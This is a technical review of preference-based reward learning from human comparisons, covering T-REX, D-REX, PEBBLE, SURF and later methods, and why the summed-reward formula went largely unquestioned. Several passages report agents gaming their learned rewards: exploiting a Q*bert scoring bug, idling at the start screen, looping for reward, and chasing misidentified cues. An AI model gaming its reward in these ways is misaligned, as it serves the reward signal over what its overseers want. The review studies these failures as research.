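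T-REX needed only 66 comparisons, whereas the 2018 agents with the scores in the table above had 6,800 labels. The demonstrations used by Ibarz and colleagues also scored, on average, 38 times as high as T-REX's. T-REX still did better in Q\*bert, Seaquest and Breakout, but worse in Beamrider, Enduro, Hero and Pong.

T-REX may have avoided the worst effects of freezing its reward model because its demonstrations ranged from poor to middling, so the model had been trained on the kind of bad play a new agent starts with. That fits what McKinney and colleagues later found, although they didn't test T-REX. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, still counts the fixed reward as a weakness, since the agent may reach states that no demonstration contains.

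### A label that contradicts the formula

In 2012, the Paris group worried that an expert may like only a fragment of a run. T-REX instead gives every fragment the ranking of the whole run it came from. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy.

Suppose that trajectory A earns 0, 0, 5 and trajectory B earns 1, 1, 1, and that the reward model already predicts these rewards exactly. A wins by 5 to 3, and the model gives it a probability of

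σ(5 − 3) = 0.881.

If both trajectories are cut to their first two steps, the sums are 0 and 2, and the model gives A a probability of σ(0 − 2) = 0.119. A person who saw only these snippets and judged by summed reward would pick B, but the label inherited from the full trajectories is still A. The loss is −log 0.119 = 2.13, compared with 0.13 for the full trajectories. Training on the snippets would make even a perfect reward model worse, because it raises the predicted reward of A's two empty steps and lowers that of B's two useful steps.

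The snippets from the last two steps have sums of 5 and 2, so their label agrees with the formula and the loss is only 0.05. Half the possible snippets of A are therefore mislabelled against B, even though the ranking is correct.

Training may succeed anyway because other pairs outvote the wrong labels. Add a third trajectory, C, which earns 0, 0, 0 and ranks last. Call the steps *idle* (reward 0), *coin* (reward 1) and *prize* (reward 5), and compare the first two steps and the last two steps of each pair:

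| Ranking | First two steps | Last two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | idle, idle beats coin, coin | idle, prize beats coin, coin |
| A over C | idle, idle beats idle, idle | idle, prize beats idle, idle |
| B over C | coin, coin beats idle, idle | coin, coin beats idle, idle |

The top left label is wrong. The label below it turns a tie into a win, but this has no effect because the two snippets are identical. With the reward for idle fixed at 0, the reward for the prize grows until regularisation stops it, because no label counts against the prize. Two labels favour the coin and one counts against it, so the loss is lowest when the model gives a pair of coins a two-thirds chance of beating a pair of idle steps, or a reward of about 0.35 per coin. The learned rewards are in the right order, but the coin is worth too little compared with the prize.

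Without C, the only labels would be the two in the top row, and the model would score idle steps above coins. Averaging over many snippets from one pair therefore isn't enough. The ranking has to include other trajectories in which the idle steps lose.

Summing the rewards also helps. Ignoring the ends of the trajectory, a random snippet that covers a twentieth of a run contains on average a twentieth of its return, so snippets from the better run have higher sums on average. For a running robot, most individual snippets from the better run will also have higher sums, because a faster run is faster nearly everywhere. This may not be true in a game decided by one late event.

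The T-REX experiments don't directly test this reasoning about the loss. The group swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. But such a swap mislabels every snippet of a pair, whereas letting snippets inherit their demonstrations' ranking mislabels some snippets even when the pair is ranked correctly.

In Enduro, agents trained on short snippets scored no points, so the group had to train on full trajectories, keeping one frame in every three to six. In the other Atari games, results improved when the better trajectory's snippet started no earlier than the worse one's. For A and B, this rule cuts the share of wrong labels from a half to a quarter. If A had earned its 5 points at the start, the rule would instead raise the share to three quarters. The rule therefore works better on tasks where good runs earn their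 points late. The group thinks it also encourages rewards that grow with progress through the game.

Averaging also rewards anything good runs have in common, whether or not it makes them good. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy labels and partly hidden states can make a reward model learn the wrong cue. Agents that maximise such a reward move away from the training data and get high predicted reward but little true reward.

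Label inheritance is still used, however. *TROFI* (2025) learns from a fixed dataset, ranking some of its trajectories and training on random parts of them with the T-REX loss.

### Rankings made from noise

T-REX still needs someone to rank the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare pairs of videos and took the majority of six answers. Between 59% and 88% of the resulting labels matched the true scores, depending on the game. Agents trained on these labels beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

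D-REX ranks runs without a person. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, train a policy to copy a few unranked demonstrations, then make it take a random action some fraction of the time. More random actions should mean worse play, so runs with a lower fraction are ranked higher. They used 20 noise levels for the simulated robots and 5 for Atari, with 100 synthetic runs per task, and passed the ranked runs to T-REX.

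Each snippet now gets its label from its run, which gets its label from its noise level. To limit labeling errors, the group dropped pairs of robot runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. Robot snippets were at most 50 steps long, and Atari snippets covered 50 to 200 frames.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all but Pong, again counting the best of three runs. The half-cheetah travelled much farther than in its single demonstration, with a return of 973 against 188. Excluding Q\*bert, where the agent exploited a known bug that gives almost unlimited points, the average gain over the best Atari demonstration was 39%.

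Some of the Atari gain doesn't come from the ranking. The summed formula can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, and both T-REX and D-REX fix it by passing the Atari rewards through a logistic curve, which makes every reward positive. An agent then gains from staying alive, whatever the labels were. Brown and colleagues checked this with an agent that received a reward of 1 per step. It beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, and it beat D-REX only in Pong. The group also had to add a few runs of an idle player at the bottom of each Atari ranking, because without them some agents sat at the start screen collecting small rewards.

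D-REX also uses only the order of the noise levels, not their size. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three noise levels the loss places the middle run's total reward exactly halfway between the other two. Runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise therefore get the same spacing as runs with 0%, 1% and 100%. In ten simulated tasks, they found that as noise increases, performance usually falls along an S-shaped curve whose form depends on the task. *Imitating the Imperfect* adds that in complex tasks performance may not fall steadily with noise.

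Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry comparison with a regression. Their network still scores a run by the undiscounted sum of its predicted per-step rewards, but it learns to match that sum to the S-shaped curve. They report a correlation of about 0.95 between the learned and true rewards, against about 0.75 for earlier work.

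## What did PEBBLE and SURF change, and what did they keep?

Demonstrations gave people something worth comparing early in training, but someone who could do the task had to supply them. In 2021, a group at Berkeley introduced PEBBLE, which doesn't need demonstrations. The agent explores on its own before anyone gives a preference, and then keeps learning from everything it has done so far. SURF, which built on PEBBLE a year later, creates extra training labels from the few that people give. Both methods are meant to get more out of each preference label, and both keep the summed formula.

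### Old steps with outdated rewards

The policy gradient methods of 2017 cope with a changing reward because they learn only from the current policy's latest steps, which they discard after each update. *Off-policy* methods store every step in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that discarding steps requires more labels as well as more computing time, presumably because people spend longer judging poor behaviour when an agent learns slowly.

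They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method with two main parts. The critic is a Q network like the one in DQfD, and the actor is a policy that learns to choose actions with high Q-values while staying somewhat random. The critic learns by reducing

(Q(s, a) − [r + γ · V(next state)])²,

where r is the reward stored with the step and V is the critic's estimate of what comes afterwards.

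The stored r is the reward model's prediction from when the agent took the step, and the model has changed since. Suppose that the buffer holds ten nearly identical steps. The agent took nine of them when the reward model predicted 0.8 for such a step, and one after new labels had lowered the prediction to −0.4. If the same future follows all ten, the critic fits their average reward, 0.68, and so overvalues behaviour that the person has since rejected.

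PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer each time the reward model changes. All ten steps then have a reward of −0.4, so the critic learns from consistent data. This takes some computing but none of the person's time. In a test on a four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance significantly.

Ibarz and colleagues had used similar relabelling in 2018, but their agent also relied on an expert's demonstrations. Lee and colleagues showed that relabelling works without demonstrations and measured how much it contributes.

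### Exploring before the first question

In the 2017 experiments, a quarter of the labels for each simulated robot were for clips of an agent acting at random. Such clips are hard to judge and show little of what the robot can do. PEBBLE's agent therefore spends its first 10,000 steps without human feedback, earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar states.

The aim of this stage is to maximise the entropy of the states the agent visits,

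H = −E[log p(s)],

where p(s) is how densely the visits cluster around state s. The entropy is high when the visits are spread widely. Nobody knows p for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, so the method estimates it from distances. Suppose that the agent has visited N states and that the k-th nearest neighbour of state s lies at distance d. A ball of radius d around s then holds about k of the N states, so the density near s is roughly k divided by N times the ball's volume. That volume grows as d^q, where q is the number of dimensions of the state. Taking the negative logarithm gives

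−log p(s) ≈ q · log d + constant.

The constant is the same for every state, so a larger distance always means a less familiar state. PEBBLE therefore gives the agent a reward of

log ‖s − s(k)‖

for each state, where s(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole buffer, and divides this by a running estimate of its spread. Before that division, a robot lying still, whose neighbour is at distance 0.1, gets −2.3, and one in a new pose at distance 2 gets 0.69.

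The agent has no information about the task at this stage, so it doesn't favor useful movements over useless ones. But it learns to move in varied ways, so the first clips people see show more than twitching. Once the reward model has been trained on the first labels, it relabels the exploratory steps along with the rest, and the critic can learn the task from them. An on-policy method would gain only a better starting policy from the exploration.

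### The reward model and its questions

The reward model between these two additions is almost the same as in 2017, with three networks and the summed formula. Lee and colleagues describe the formula's assumptions in one sentence, and their version omits the 10% allowance for random answers.

Each reward network now passes its output through the tanh function, which keeps every predicted reward between −1 and 1. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same bound to narrow down the many reward functions that fit the same labels, although a small constant added to every step still cancels when two segments are compared.

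The group compared three ways of choosing which pairs to show. The first picks pairs at random, and the second picks those on which the three networks disagree most, as in 2017. The third picks those whose predicted probability has the highest entropy, which means it is closest to 50%. Entropy is 0.693 at 50% and 0.199 at 95%.

The disagreement and entropy rules can favour different pairs. If all three networks give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, the disagreement rule skips the pair, while the entropy rule puts it first. The entropy rule therefore selects pairs that the reward model scores as ties. Some of these will be real ties, and the answers to those add little.

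PEBBLE uses the entropy rule by default. Both uncertainty-based rules beat random choice on the four-legged robot but not on the two simpler walking and running tasks. They made little difference on easy robot-arm tasks and generally helped on harder ones.

### What the labels bought

The main experiments used the same kind of error-free synthetic teacher as the 2017 work. The tasks involved three simulated robots that walk or run, from the DeepMind Control Suite, and six robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The last column below estimates how long the largest label budget in each row would take at the 2017 contractors' pace of about 1,000 labels an hour.

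| Tasks | Steps per clip | Label budgets | Time for the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run, Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk | 50 | 400, 700, 1,400 | about 1.4 hours |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 10 | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 | about 10 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 10 | 25,000, 50,000 | about 50 hours |

For comparison, the group rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy learner, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and called it Preference PPO. On the walking and running tasks, Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100 labels. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own learner trained on the true reward helps separate the effect of the labels from the difference in learning speed between SAC and PPO. Preference PPO also improved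 on two of the three robots when the group gave it the exploration stage.

On the robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC on every task and beat Preference PPO with as many labels or fewer. Each curve averages ten runs, a clear improvement on the 2017 figures. But the budgets require far more labels than a person would want to give. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, call such numbers impractical, citing the 25,000 queries PEBBLE needed to learn to open a drawer.

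The group also compared longer segments with single steps on the four-legged robot, and longer segments worked better. They credit the extra context, but a synthetic teacher doesn't need context. As with the single frames tested in 2017, a likelier reason is that each label on a longer segment adjusts more predicted rewards. None of the ablations replaced the sum with another way of scoring a segment.

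### Fifty questions for a backflip

In a smaller set of experiments, the authors supplied the labels themselves. They watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with another 50, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They could also teach variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning the other way.

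The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, 18 times as many as PEBBLE's. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two Hoppers come from different task collections, the labellers in both cases knew the method well, and neither group measured the quality of the flips. But a reduction this large is probably due in part to the exploration stage, since an agent that already throws itself about gives the labeller something like a flip to choose early on.

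The group also taught a two-legged Walker to walk on both legs, using 200 comparisons made by people. An agent trained on the benchmark's reward had earned the maximum score while using only one leg. A synthetic teacher could not have corrected this, because it takes its preferences from the same reward.

### Labels from the model's own predictions

PEBBLE's buffer was full of behaviour, but only a tiny part of it was labelled. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used the rest through *pseudo-labelling*, a technique from image recognition in which a model's confident predictions become training labels.

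SURF draws pairs of segments from the buffer that nobody has judged. If the reward model gives one segment a probability above one half, that segment becomes the winner. The pair counts only when that probability also exceeds a threshold τ. The loss for one labelled and one unlabelled pair is

loss = L(labelled pair, person's label) + λ · L(unlabelled pair, pseudo-label) · c,

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss, c is 1 if the prediction clears the threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues used λ = 1, four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one in each training batch, and a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task.

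The summed formula makes even a 99% threshold easy to reach. The table shows the difference in summed reward that each threshold requires, and the average difference per step this amounts to in a 60-step segment. The last column shows how strongly training on a pair exactly at the threshold pushes each predicted reward up or down.

| Threshold | Gap between sums | Average gap per step | Push at the threshold |
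|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.115 | 0.001 |

Predicted rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so an average difference of 0.08 per step is small. Over 60 steps it adds up to 4.8, which the formula converts into a near-certain preference for the segment with the higher total. The sum counts each step as separate evidence, even though neighbouring steps of a walking robot look almost the same.

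The last column shows that a single pseudo-label changes little, since it makes the model only slightly more confident in what it already predicts. Park and colleagues describe this as making the predictions on unlabelled pairs more decisive. Pseudo-labels still helped when the group tested them alone, so many small changes presumably add up.

Pseudo-labels also change what the probabilities mean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% prediction means that a person would choose the other clip once in a hundred times. The pseudo-label treats the favored clip as certain to be chosen, so training on it pushes the clips' summed rewards further apart. This is harmless with a synthetic teacher that never errs, but with people it would make the reward model more confident than their answers justify. Pseudo-labels also reinforce the model's confident mistakes. SURF limits this by recomputing the pseudo-labels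 at every training step, so a mistake lasts only until the person's labels have changed the prediction.

### Cropping the clips

SURF's second addition is *temporal cropping*. A labelled pair consists of two 60-step segments. At each training step, SURF picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, crops each segment to that length at an independently chosen random position, and trains on the two crops with the original label. One labelled pair can yield 1,441 different pairs of crops, although most of them overlap heavily.

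The two crops always have the same length because, as Park and colleagues explain in a footnote, the preference predictor uses the sum of the rewards. If every step in both clips has a predicted reward of 0.5, a 55-step crop sums to 27.5 and a 45-step crop to 22.5, so the formula gives the longer crop a 99.3% chance of being preferred even when the behaviour is the same.

Comparisons between segments of equal length also can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, because it cancels when the two sums are compared. For this reason, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that synthetic teachers need segments of different lengths when the task's reward is a constant penalty per step.

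Cropping and pseudo-labelling complement each other in SURF, which computes the pseudo-label on the full segments and then trains on the crops. If the summed rewards of the two segments differ by 4.6 before cropping but only by 1 after, the loss gradient on each predicted reward grows in magnitude from 0.01 to 0.27. This trains the model to predict the same preference for slightly different versions of a pair, as data augmentation does in image recognition.

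### How much SURF gained

Park and colleagues added SURF to PEBBLE and compared it with plain PEBBLE on three walking and running robots and six robot-arm tasks, using a synthetic teacher and five runs per curve. SURF did better on every robot-arm task with the same number of queries, and it matched SAC trained on the true reward on four of the six. On Window Open, it matched SAC with 400 queries, compared with the 2,500 reported for PEBBLE in 2021.

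SURF also outperformed PEBBLE on the walking and running robots, with budgets of 100 or 1,000 queries. The group says these take "only few human minutes". At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, 100 queries do take 5 to 8 minutes, but 1,000 would take about an hour.

SURF's queries are also slightly longer than PEBBLE's. According to the settings in the paper, SURF collects 60-step segments to leave room for cropping, while PEBBLE uses 50-step ones. For the same number of queries, SURF's teacher therefore judges a fifth more behaviour. This difference favours SURF but is too small to explain a sixfold saving.

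Most of the ablations used the two-legged Walker and 100 queries:

- Pseudo-labelling and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and both together worked best. The group saw the same pattern on Window Open with 400 queries and on a hammering task with 10,000.
- SURF beat PEBBLE at every budget from 50 to 400 queries, by the most at 50 and 100.
- Multiplying the states in a segment by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 also helped, but less than cropping. Adding random noise to the states made results worse.
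- Performance held up with thresholds of 0.97 and above but dropped at 0.95. It also fell slightly with seven unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.
- Widening the range of crop lengths helped up to a point, and the widest range did slightly worse than the one before it.

In a separate test, the agents received images instead of joint angles and speeds. SURF again beat PEBBLE, and with 200 queries on the Walker it came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward.

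In the later paper *Meta-Reward-Net*, Liu, Bai and colleagues report almost the same return for SURF as for PEBBLE on the three walking and running robots. They ran SURF's released code ten times on each robot, with 100 queries for the Walker and the Cheetah and 700 for the Quadruped. They were promoting a competing method, so they had no reason to get the best out of SURF, but they used twice as many runs as the SURF paper. The size of SURF's advantage is therefore uncertain, at least on these three robots.

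### Does a preference survive cropping?

Cropping relies on Park and colleagues' assumption that a teacher who prefers one clip to another will usually still prefer it after both have been slightly shifted or shortened. This seems reasonable for a walking robot, since someone who likes its gait over 60 steps will probably like it over 50. But the summed formula also predicts which of the shorter clips the teacher will prefer, and that prediction can differ from the original preference.

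Suppose clip A earns nothing for 55 steps and then 1 point in each of its last five steps, for a total of 5. Clip B earns 0.05 at every step, for a total of 3. The formula gives A an 88% chance of winning, and the person chooses A. If both clips are then cropped to 50 steps, B's crop always sums to 2.5. A's crop can start at any of 11 positions, but only three include enough of the last five steps to beat 2.5. In the other eight, B has the higher sum even though the label still favors A. If A's crop misses the last five steps entirely, the formula gives A a 7.6% chance of winning and the loss is 2.58, compared with 0.13 for the full clips.

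Across all of SURF's crop lengths, about 70% of the crops of A would have the wrong label in this sense. The cause is label inheritance, which also made T-REX's snippets contradict the rankings of whole demonstrations. The problem is milder in SURF because it keeps at least three quarters of each clip, while T-REX took 50-step snippets from runs of 1,000 steps.

The crops are more likely to conflict with the inherited label when the reward is spread unevenly. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, cutting 15 steps from each of two clips can shift the gap between their sums by up to 30. As with T-REX's snippets, this is less of a problem for a steady gait than for a game decided by one late event, and the SURF experiments include no game of that kind. Park and colleagues do not report how often their synthetic teacher would have disagreed with the inherited label after seeing only the crops, although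 a program could have counted this.

In the background example, many different per-step rewards explained the same label. Cropping favours the ones that are spread evenly over the clip. Take a 60-step clip that beat an idle clip whose steps all have a predicted reward of 0. One reward model gives the winning clip 0.1 per step, for a total of 6, and another gives 1 to each of the last six steps and 0 to the rest. On the full segments, both give the winning clip a 99.8% chance of being preferred. After cropping to 50 steps, the even model always predicts a sum of 5 and has almost no loss. The other model predicts a sum of 0 for five of the 11 possible crops, and its loss on those is 0.69.

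For a steady gait, an evenly spread reward is probably close to the truth and easier for an agent to learn from, which may be much of why cropping works. But when a person chose the clip for its last half second, the same push toward even rewards spreads credit over steps that had nothing to do with the choice.

SURF's experiments don't show whether people's preferences stay the same when segments are cropped, because a program supplied every label. SURF notes in a footnote that human teachers would be ideal but would make quantitative evaluation slow and difficult.

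### Other successors of 2021 and 2022

Four other papers from 2022 also set out to reduce the number of labels. Each changed a different part of the system:

| Work | What it altered | What it added | Is the sum still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUNE, by Liang and colleagues | Exploration | A bonus for steps on which the reward networks disagree | Yes |
| Few-shot learning, by Hejna and Sadigh | Data | A reward model trained first on ten other tasks | Yes |
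| REED, in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* | Network features | A second training goal, predicting what follows each action | Yes |
| Meta-Reward-Net, by Liu and colleagues | Optimisation | A second loss that checks the critic against the labels | Yes, but the second loss doesn't use it |

RUNE keeps PEBBLE's exploration stage and continues to reward exploration afterwards. The agent's reward is the average prediction of the three reward networks plus their standard deviation times a coefficient that starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. This encourages behaviour whose reward the labels haven't yet determined. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, average success rose from 80% to 100%, and on Window Close with 500 labels it rose from 86% to 99%.

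Some of these gains are based on very few runs. PEBBLE's result on Sweep Into was 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 over five runs, which is what four successes and one complete failure would give, so the improvement may depend on a single run. Exploration also remains an open problem. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) finds that existing methods often settle too early on poor policies.

Hejna and Sadigh reduce the number of new labels needed by using old ones. They train a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, looking for weights that fit a new task after a few training steps. Each time new labels arrive, they return to those weights and adapt them again to all the new task's labels. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets, the method reached close to 100% success on almost all of six new robot-arm tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels.

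The saving does not count the labels for the ten earlier tasks. In the experiments, these labels required no human effort because a program produced them by comparing the summed true rewards of each pair of segments. The method therefore uses summed rewards both to produce the old labels and to fit a model to them.

REED comes closest to criticising the formula. It points out that the reward model scores each step independently and that the formula "simply sums" the results, so the reward model has no direct information about what an action leads to. REED keeps the sum but trains part of the network to also predict the next state from the current state and action. This training uses every step in the buffer, which is far more data than the labels cover. With 50 labels, PEBBLE reached 38% of the performance of an agent with the true reward on the four-legged robot and 21% on the two-legged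 one, and REED raised these to 83% and 66%. Results on the robot-arm tasks were mixed. One of the two versions of REED collapsed, and the other improved a good deal on Sweep Into but, with the largest number of labels, did not improve on Button Press.

Meta-Reward-Net is the only one of the four that partly leaves the sum. It fits the reward model with the usual loss and also adjusts it so that the critic trained on its rewards will predict the labels. For this second purpose, Liu and colleagues score a segment by the critic's estimate for its first step:

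P(A preferred to B) = σ(Q(first step of A) − Q(first step of B)).

They justify this by treating the Q-value as the clip's expected return. But the Q-value estimates the discounted reward until the end of the episode, assuming the agent follows its current policy after the first action. It doesn't depend on what happens in the rest of the clip. If two clips start with the same pose and action, and the robot falls in only one of them, both get the same Q-value.

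The critic's estimate also depends heavily on where a clip begins, which the 2017 contractors were told to ignore. Liu and colleagues say both losses are necessary and acknowledge that their method can't tell good actions from bad ones within one trajectory. The method beat PEBBLE and SURF with few labels, but the gap narrowed as the number of labels grew from 100 to 2,000.

### The same code underneath

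These methods share software as well as a formula. In 2021, Lee and colleagues released the code for *B-Pref*, the benchmark with imperfect simulated teachers, and offered the benchmark as a common starting point for research. The code includes an implementation of PEBBLE, a method introduced by three of the four *B-Pref* authors.

Park et al. and Liang et al. both say they built on the released PEBBLE code, and both link to a B-Pref repository. REED's experiments use B-Pref's policy and preference-learning code. Liu et al. ran B-Pref's versions of SAC, Preference PPO and PEBBLE as baselines, and built their own code on B-Pref's and SURF's.

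PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE share settings as well as code. Each uses three reward networks with three layers of 256 units, a tanh bound on the output and a learning rate of 0.0003. Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote all three papers, as well as B-Pref. A researcher who started from this code got a reward model that already added up its predictions, so they didn't have to write that part or decide on it.

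## Why did few researchers question the sum before 2022?

Nobody seems to have studied why few researchers questioned the sum, so the explanations here are inferences from how researchers designed and reported their experiments. The best-supported one is that the usual experiments couldn't show the sum to be wrong. The formula was also easy to fit, and it produced agents that worked. The method spread through work on language models in a form where the sum makes no difference, but that can't explain why people who trained robots and game-playing agents kept the sum.

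### How many researchers made the choice?

Knox and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nearly all recent work relied on the summed formula, citing twelve works from 2017 to 2022. They don't say how they chose these works, and they were proposing a rival formula. Still, the claim fits the published work, from the 2017 system and the 2018 Atari agents to T-REX, PEBBLE and SURF.

The twelve works represent fewer than twelve separate decisions to sum rewards. Five of them train language models on comparisons of single responses, where there are no per-step rewards to add up. The other seven come from three groups of co-authors. Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2017 and the 2018 Atari systems. Dorsa Sadigh co-wrote the 2017 driving study and a 2021 paper with Erdem Bıyık. Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote PEBBLE, B-Pref and a 2022 paper on robot skills. Anca Dragan, who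 worked on both the driving study and B-Pref, connects the last two groups. The agreement among these papers is therefore weak evidence that many people had considered the sum and found it sound.

### Who departed from it?

In 2012, Wilson and colleagues scored short runs by their distance from a target policy, but later work adopted the short runs without the score. From the 2017 system to PEBBLE, every method that compared clips weighted all steps equally, and none relaxed the per-step assumption further than letting a reward depend on the last few observations.

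The closest thing to a challenge came from research on a different kind of feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues studied people who train an agent by praising or punishing individual actions in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Earlier methods had assumed that this feedback depends on the action and the situation but not on how the agent usually behaves.

The group tested this with online workers, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The dog followed a script. In the first two episodes it walked badly, acceptably or well, depending on the condition. In the third it always took the acceptable route, a detour around the green squares. The table shows the feedback on the first step of the third episode, which was the same step in all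 three conditions.

| The dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable: the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest permitted path | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punish it otherwise. A fixed reward for that step in that place can't be positive for one dog and negative for another.

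MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback is closer to the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do. If three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3, the second has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 while the agent nearly always takes the first, but 2 − 3 = −1 once the agent has learned to take the third. Their algorithm, COACH, uses the person's feedback in place of the critic's estimate in an actor-critic method. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

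They also had a practical objection to treating feedback as a reward. Earlier studies had found that agents trained this way get stuck in cycles that repeatedly earn positive feedback, much like the reward pits that Ibarz and colleagues described in 2018.

The work on COACH contained one ingredient of the 2022 alternative. If each action has an advantage, the natural score for a clip is the sum of its advantages, which equals the clip's negative regret when the advantages are measured against the best possible policy. But COACH learns from comments on single actions, and MacGlashan and colleagues did not discuss comparing clips. Their main finding also seems less of a problem for comparisons. If a person's standards rise as the agent improves, she judges both clips in a pair more harshly, and a shift that is equal for both cancels in the difference between their scores. That may be why the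 finding had little effect on work with clips, although I know of no author who gives this reason.

This line of research continued but did not cover comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues analysed what COACH learns from three types of feedback (policy, reward and advantage). They found that it can go wrong with each type and proposed a variant that they prove converges for all three. So by 2021, researchers in a neighbouring area were openly asking what a person's feedback measures.

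Among researchers who did compare clips, the clearest departure from the sum is the simulated "myopic" teacher in *B-Pref*. Lee and colleagues reasoned that someone who has just watched a clip may remember its end best, so this teacher discounts earlier steps. With its discount factor of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight. However, the reward model still fitted a plain sum to these labels. They acknowledged that ignoring a teacher's biases could lead to poor inferences about preferences, and left building such biases into the learner to future work.

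### What could the experiments have shown?

Most experiments took their labels from a synthetic teacher that adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. The reward model also assumes that labels come from summed rewards, so at least one reward function, the true one, explains every label. If such an experiment fails, the cause must be something other than the sum, such as too few labels or poor exploration. The B-Pref teachers that skip pairs, declare ties or make mistakes also start from the sum, and only the myopic one weights the steps unequally. The practice continued after 2022. *RIME* (2024), a method for coping with wrong labels, uses a teacher that declares a tie when two sums differ by less than a tenth of what the current agent earns on average over a clip of that length. The papers document these choices, so it is almost certain that most published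 tests could not have shown the sum to be wrong.

Researchers also evaluated the agent rather than the formula. *B-Pref* scores an agent by dividing its average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues explain that testing algorithms on real people is slow, and that nobody has access to a person's true reward function to check the result against. In their experiments, agents often did poorly with a simulated teacher that chose clips with exactly the probabilities the summed-reward model assigns. Agents did well with an error-free teacher, even though it violates the model's assumption about noise, because noisy labels carry less information. A researcher who looked only at returns therefore could not have told which teacher the formula described correctly.

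McKinney and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier work mostly judged reward models by the agent trained alongside them. They argue that a method judged this way really learns a policy, with the reward model as an aid during training.

The sum could have failed in the runs that did use human labels. In 2017 and 2018, agents trained on human labels did worse than agents trained on synthetic labels in several games. Each time, the researchers had other explanations, such as careless answers, disagreement between contractors, or an annotator who cared about something other than points. These explanations may well be right. An annotator who likes to see the ball hit may still add up her rewards, even though they differ from the game's.

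No experiment separated what people value from how they combine it. The 2017 group already held back some labels to check for overfitting, so it could have made a start with little extra work by testing whether a discounted or weighted sum predicted those human choices better than the plain sum.

### Why a wrong formula could still work

Good results would have discouraged questions about the sum even if people never judged clips that way. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why the formula works so well in practice although it describes people badly. They asked what happens when people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by the sum.

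The learner still has to assign each step a number so that the totals explain the choices. Regret is also a total over steps, so the numbers that fit best are each action's advantage over the best one available. In the thermostat example, when the room is at 60 degrees, the true reward is 0 whether the heater is on or off. But turning the heater on has an advantage of 0, while leaving it off has an advantage of about −1.6, because each step with the heater off delays the room's arrival in the rewarded band.

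An agent that treats these numbers as rewards ends up with the right policy. The best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent reaches the highest possible total, 0, only by choosing a best action every time. The agent also gets immediate feedback on whether an action was good. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm trained faster on learned numbers of this kind than on the true reward. This would also fit the 2017 result in which robots trained on 1,400 synthetic labels slightly outperformed robots trained on the true reward, though those labels came from sums, not regret.

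Errors in the learned numbers can still cause failures. If the numbers around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent can go round it forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will end the episode even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that takes the action with the highest learned number. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. They warn against concluding from their paper that the sum is safe.

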